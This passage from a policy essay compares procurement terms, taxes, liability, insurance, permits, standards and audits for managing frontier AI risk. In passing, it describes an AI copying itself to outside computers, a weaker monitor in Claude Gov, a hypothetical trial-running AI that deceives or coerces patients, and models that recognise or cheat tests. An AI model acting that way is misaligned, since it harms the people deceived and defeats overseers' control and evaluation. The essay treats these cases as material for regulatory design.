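Governments could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on which restrictions a seller may impose before they sign. A contract could list the uses a seller may exclude, require notice before the seller adds another, and give the buyer time to switch suppliers if the two sides can't agree. This would address the department's legitimate worry about surprises in the middle of an operation. It wouldn't settle who should decide about autonomous weapons, which is a question for legislators more than for purchasing officers.

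### European, British and Californian terms

European public buyers can use a voluntary set of model contract clauses for AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a public benefit, and a lighter version for other systems. Buyers have to add their own terms on matters such as payment and liability.

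The full version requires more protection for third parties than GSA's clause does. The supplier has to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those of people who never use the system. It must also keep technical records, allow human oversight and meet agreed levels of accuracy and security. These duties are easier to apply to a system with one defined job, such as ranking housing applications, than to a general model that can do thousands of things. They also don't cover the developer's internal use of other models.

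Britain relies more on guidance than on standard terms. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, tells officials to understand a system's limits, keep meaningful human control and involve purchasing specialists from the start. A separate procurement note helps buyers ask whether bidders used AI to write their bids or will use it to deliver the service. Each department can still decide how much to require, so a developer can't count on any particular safety feature winning it business across the government.

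Since 2024, California has required its agencies to assess the risks of generative AI before they buy it. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order telling state officials to develop new certifications in which AI sellers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The order also lets the state make its own judgment about a company that the federal government has labelled a supply chain risk. A restriction that hurts a developer's chances of selling to the federal government may therefore help it sell to California.

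These Californian certifications would, in principle, reward companies for protecting third parties. But a company that only has to describe its policies can do so cheaply, and none of the three subjects covers a model that escapes its developer's control.

### Whether developers have changed anything to win a contract

The Anthropic case is the clearest evidence that a public buyer can change a developer's behavior, though the change was towards fewer restrictions. By January 2026 the company's terms for defense users permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Claude Gov, its model for national security customers, had a weaker monitor than the commercial version. The monitor recorded a risk score for each request, but it couldn't intervene, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. During the negotiations, the company offered to give up most of its remaining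 restrictions.

Claude Gov was not necessarily dangerous. Vetted officials on secure computers are less likely to misuse a model than anonymous members of the public, and an intelligence service can't work with a model that won't discuss weapons. Still, the company made these changes for a customer whose agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, which is small compared with its private sales. Prestige, or a wish to help national security, may have mattered as much as the money.

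Public buyers may have improved developers' security. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude also gained the highest levels of federal cloud security approval for unclassified work. The company probably changed some of its security practices to meet these requirements, but the court's account doesn't list any changes. Better protection against theft also helps outsiders if it covers the models the company sells to everyone else.

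There seems to be no well-documented case of a developer making a frontier model harder to misuse or easier to control in order to win a public contract. The GSA clause is too new to have produced one. An early sign of such an effect would be developers giving private customers the same record of an agent's steps that they must now give federal agencies.

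## Choosing between taxes, purchases, liability and rules

A government that wants safer AI can tax developers or buy from them. It can also hold them liable for accidents, require them to carry accident insurance, issue a limited number of permits, or ban what it considers too dangerous. The best choice depends largely on how well the government can determine how much harm a model might do, what safety costs the developer, and whether the developer has done the safety work.

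### A price or a limit

A corrective tax puts a price on harm and lets the developer decide how much to prevent. A limit fixes how much the developer must prevent, but not what that will cost. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each is better. The choice matters only when the government is unsure of the costs or benefits, because if it knew them all it could get the same result either way.

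Let C″ be the rise in the cost of the next unit of safety with each unit added. B″ is the matching change in its benefit, which is negative because later units help less. The variance σ² measures how wrong the government may be about the developer's cost. On average, a tax at a fixed rate then beats a limit by approximately

σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²).

Suppose the government's estimate of the cost of the next unit is $4 billion too high or too low, and the cost of the next unit rises by $2 billion with each unit. If the benefit of the next unit falls by $1 billion with each unit, the tax is better by $2 billion on average. If that benefit falls by $6 billion with each unit, the limit is better by $8 billion on average.

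When every unit of safety is worth about the same, the government can set a price equal to that value and let the developer decide how much safety to provide. But it needs to set the quantity directly if falling slightly short would be terrible. Weitzman's example is a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight might bring too few planes, so it is better to order the flights.

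The government's uncertainty about the benefits doesn't appear in the formula because it makes a tax and a limit worse by the same amount, provided it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs. So the enormous disagreement about how dangerous AI is isn't by itself a reason to prefer a limit to a tax.

### Which one suits loss of control

The invented example is an ideal case for a price rather than a limit, even though an AI system's escape from human control would be a sudden event. The tax falls on the probability of a catastrophe, and expected harm rises steadily with that probability. Each percentage point costs society an expected $50 billion, whether the risk goes from 1% to 2% or from 5% to 6%.

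But somebody has to measure the probability. Suppose an assessor can measure only a model's score on a test of working without supervision. The risk stays at 1% up to a score of 80, then jumps to 10% because the model becomes able to copy itself to outside computers. That jump adds $450 billion of expected harm. The government charges $1 billion a point because it thinks another point is worth less than that to the developer. If a point is actually worth $1.5 billion, the charge won't stop the developer from going past 80. A limit of 70, ten points stricter than necessary, would cost the developer only $15 billion.

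Weitzman's analysis gives two more reasons to lean towards limits rather than taxes for frontier AI. First, a model that is unusually expensive to make safe may also be unusually dangerous, in which case a tax would lead its developer to do less safety work when society needs it most. Second, taxes work best with many independent producers, because those that can reduce harm at the lowest cost make most of the reductions. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they use similar technology, so taxes have less of this advantage.

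Greenhouse gases are different because their harm depends on a stock that builds up over time. Newell and Pizer found in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price on emissions brings several times the expected net benefit of a limit.

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, reply that Weitzman's case for limits holds only if the tax has a single fixed rate. A government could instead charge very little for scores up to 80 and $450 billion for any score above that. A limit is an extreme tax, zero on one side of a line and prohibitive on the other. They show that a tax equal to expected harm works better than a limit even when the harm is uncertain, because the developer knows its own costs and the government doesn't need to know them.

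This is convincing for a factory that can pay the tax and whose emissions an inspector can measure. But an AI developer may be unable to pay for the worst risks, and nobody can yet measure them well. Weitzman noted that a pass-fail check can be much easier than continuous measurement. Inspectors would struggle to record how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but they can easily see whether the owner has installed the required equipment. Similarly, a government can tax the risks that assessors can estimate, and set a limit where a model gains an ability that nobody can show is controllable.

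### Making developers pay after an accident

Liability spares the government from setting a price in advance, but because a developer's losses are capped, ordinary damages only weakly deter the largest harms. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that points to a much larger danger, courts should award punitive damages in addition to compensating the victim.

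His example is an AI that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some of them, and a few fall ill and sue. A more capable system with the same fault might have caused a catastrophe. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

S = N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A).

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate, estimated as of when the developer trained or released the system. C_P is the plaintiff's own harm, and C_T is the total harm the system is expected to cause that courts can compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the danger, and 0.2 if they cut the danger by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure over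 all the injuries.

At a 2% risk, N for the invented firm is $84 billion. Suppose its model does $2 billion of ordinary harm, including $20 million to one hospital, whose injury is typical. The hospital gets $840 million in punitive damages, and all the plaintiffs together get $84 billion. Safety work would have cut the total to $42 billion, so the firm has the same incentive as under the full corrective tax.

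That works only if a smaller accident is likely. If the chance of one is 10%, the awards would have to total $840 billion to average $84 billion, but the firm is worth only $800 billion. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that his proposal can't deal with dangers that give no warning. He also sees that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger, so he wants courts to give E_P a lot of weight.

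The proposal would need new law in the United States. Victims now generally have to prove negligence, and punitive damages require malice or recklessness. There is also no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that hasn't happened. Weil wants strict liability instead of negligence, and in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite. He thinks legislatures should act early because courts can't announce their rules in advance. If AI advanced very quickly, the first cases might finish too late to influence anyone.

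A jury would also need an estimate of N, which Weil suggests getting from evaluations of the model. A tax assessor needs the same estimate. If it is accurate enough for a court to use, the government can also use it to set a tax, which it can collect before an accident happens. Liability is more useful for harms that nobody thought to include in the tax, because victims can sue even if the government didn't foresee those harms.

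Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues against three other writers who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. But Weil lists many limits of liability, including that it doesn't pay for safety research that rivals can copy, may not correct a race, and has little influence on government officials.

### Compulsory insurance

An insurer with its own money at stake has a reason to inspect a developer, and it may be less optimistic than the developer's founders. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that compulsory insurance can reduce harm if the law is narrow and demanding. Such a law would cover only catastrophic risks from a few major developers, ideally through one specialized insurer jointly owned by those developers. It would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they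 insure. A law that made thousands of businesses buy cover of about $100 million for all kinds of mishaps would do much less. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't fund the research.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes holding AI developers to strict but limited liability, as in the nuclear power industry. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and sets premiums partly by what the inspections find. Limiting liability makes the risk easier to insure, but it also leaves harm above the limit out of the developer's calculations.

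Insurers' own limited resources are the main obstacle. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and that much larger ones are almost uninsurable. If the invented firm had to buy $30 billion of cover, halving the risk would cut a fair premium from $600 million to $300 million. The safety work would then be worth $8.3 billion to the firm instead of $8 billion, which is still too little for the firm to do it. The cover would have to exceed $200 billion to change the firm's decision, and only a government could guarantee that much.

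Insuring the developer's customers instead doesn't solve the problem. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with the publicly stated coverage of 26 insurance products and exclusions. It singles out the failure of an AI model that many businesses share, because all of them could file claims at once. Insurers depend on most of their customers not making claims at the same time.

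Insurance is therefore better suited to medium-sized accidents and to smaller developers that couldn't pay for them. Premiums also have to depend on how careful the developer is. Trout thinks compensation funds paid for by a flat tax, such as the American fund for oil spills, give companies no reason to take care. An AI fund that charged every developer the same rate would have the same problem.

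### Permits that developers can trade

Under cap-and-trade, a government issues a limited number of permits to pollute, and companies that pollute less can sell their spare ones. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a similar system for the computing that companies use to run AI models for customers. The proposal is meant to save energy and help smaller companies compete, not to make AI safer.

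In their model, a company trades off the cost of computing against better performance. It uses

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

units of computing, where *a* is the cost of a unit, *b* is the price of a permit and *k* measures how quickly performance improves with more computing. If *k* is 1 and a permit costs three times as much as the computing itself, the company uses half as much as it would without permits. As with a compute tax, using less computing doesn't by itself make a model safer. The proposal also deliberately exempts training.

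A government could issue permits for assessed risk instead. Four developers with a 2% risk each might get permits for 4 percentage points in total, and those that could cut their risk cheaply would sell permits to the others. This would cap the total risk even if the government didn't know what safety costs. But in a race, a developer may refuse to sell to a rival. If not having the permit would cut the rival's chance at the $2 trillion prize by 5 percentage points, withholding it could be worth up to $100 billion. With so few traders, permits would probably work much worse than they do for power stations.

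Bornstein and Bedi also mention a deposit that an AI company would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems for a set period. The deposit ensures there is some money to collect, which helps with small or foreign developers. It doesn't raise the most a company can lose, since the deposit is the company's own money.

### Minimum standards, and how they can backfire

A minimum standard is the simplest way to keep competition from influencing developers' safety decisions, since no developer falls behind if all of them comply. But its effect depends on who has to meet it.

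*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. They agree how to share the revenue, then the developer invests in safety, then the specialist adds more. In the simplest version, revenue is *r* times the final level of safety, and each side's cost is a constant times the square of the safety it adds.

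With *r* = 4, equal shares and both constants equal to 1, each side adds 1 unit of safety when there is no regulation, so the final level is 2. The developer earns half of 8, minus its cost of 1, which is 3. A law requiring the specialist's product to reach 1.6 lowers safety from 2 to 1.6, even though the product already exceeds the requirement. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 1.6 units to stay in business. The developer then earns half of 6.4, or 3.2, at no cost, so it prefers to add nothing.

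Requiring the developer to supply at least 1 unit brings the level back to 2. More generally, Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can make the product safer and leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

Tsoy finds no such effect in his model of travel agencies and their chatbot provider. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Whether payment is agreed before or after the investment probably matters a lot. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates its fee, so it can charge agencies for the safety work it saves them. In the example above, the developer's share is already fixed when it invests, so it gains nothing by saving the specialist money. A regulator could therefore look at how real developers charge, since backfiring is more likely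 where they take a fixed share of revenue than where they can charge more for a safer model.

Both models assume that companies obey the standard. Catastrophic risks are a further reason to regulate the general developer, because a hospital's software supplier can't do much about a model that escapes from the developer's computers.

### The measurement they all need

Taxes, punitive damages, insurance premiums and permits all require an estimate of risk. A standard requires a test, and a public buyer needs to know whether the seller has kept its promises. Choosing liability because risk is too hard to assess for a tax leaves courts with the same problem.

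One trustworthy audit could serve several of these purposes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and see confidential material such as training processes and records of decisions. They also want a body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, as the United States has for the auditors of listed companies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer.

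Illinois will require annual audits of AI developers from 2028, though developers will probably have replaced today's models several times by then. California is setting up a registry of auditors, which could help buyers find one, but somebody needs to remove the bad ones. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch internal use, which a yearly audit may miss, but the companies can end the arrangement because it is voluntary.

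The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines of up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $138 million based on 2025 revenue, or about $2 billion based on its latest quarterly revenue, annualized. Even the larger fine would only just match what the hypothetical firm saves by skipping its safety work, and only if the Commission always caught the violation.

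### Using several at once

A refunded charge, a public contract and a minimum standard can all rely on the same audit, which saves money and makes the audit worth doing thoroughly. Sharing an audit also makes cheating more tempting, because a developer that fooled the auditor would get a lower tax bill, the contract and permission to release its model. Random checks by a second auditor would therefore be a sensible precaution.

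Some combinations of policies charge a firm twice for the same harm. If the hypothetical firm faced both the full corrective tax and Weil's punitive damages, the safety work would save it $42 billion in tax, $42 billion in damages and $8 billion of its own expected losses. It would be willing to spend up to $92 billion on work worth $50 billion to society. Courts could avoid this by deducting the tax already paid from the damages.

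Other policies cancel each other out when combined. The full corrective tax stops the invented firm from building a model that isn't worth its risk, because building it would leave the firm $30 billion worse off. If another ministry offered slightly more than that in subsidized data centers, the firm would build the model. Legal protection can have a similar effect. Bornstein and Bedi describe a proposal by Dean Ball to protect certified companies from lawsuits over misuse of their products. A certified developer would then have less reason to take precautions the certificate didn't require.

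### Rival states

Countries face much the same problem as racing companies. Suppose the accident's harm would be spread evenly over the world's population, and the American government counted only harm to Americans, who are about 4% of it. The government would set the multiplier on assessed risk at about $180 billion instead of $4.2 trillion. The firm would then skip the safety work, which is profitable only if the multiplier is just over $200 billion or more. If the United States and China agreed to each count harm to both populations, the multiplier would be about $900 billion, enough to make the safety work profitable.

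Countries acting separately may also choose the wrong kind of measure. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) finds that each country would apply the original test to its own costs and benefits. In the earlier example, each extra unit of safety was worth $6 billion less than the last. For a country that bears 4% of the harm, the drop is only $0.24 billion, so it prefers a tax even though a limit would be better for the world.

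Countries could also check compliance with an international limit more easily than with an agreed tax, at least for released models. A government could collect the tax from its developers and quietly return the money as subsidies, and other countries would struggle to prove it. Secret internal use of a forbidden model would be much harder to detect than a release, and governments may not want foreign inspectors in laboratories that also do military work.

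Without an international agreement, strict rules may push developers to other countries. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's court judgments, so that a developer can't escape liability by keeping its assets abroad. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, so these treaties wouldn't help much against a government's own AI project, which only another government can bargain over.

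### Matching the instrument to the failure

| Failure | Best-suited instrument | What it needs | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | Tax on assessed risk | An assessor the developer doesn't choose | Assessed risk falls but incidents in real use don't |
| Capped loss | Tax paid before an accident, with compulsory insurance for smaller developers | Money or cover in place before release | A developer goes bankrupt with most of its victims unpaid |
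| Hidden quality | Audits, with public purchases that require them | Auditors with access to confidential records | Certified systems fail as often as others |
| Safety knowledge that rivals can copy | Grants and prizes that require publication | Experts who can judge the results | Developers ignore the published methods |
| A race | The same standard or speed limit for every developer | Proof that rivals are complying, including abroad | A developer gets ahead through work nobody inspected |
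| Danger that jumps at a threshold | A limit set well below the threshold | A test that models can't recognize or cheat | Models pass the test and then do what it should have ruled out |
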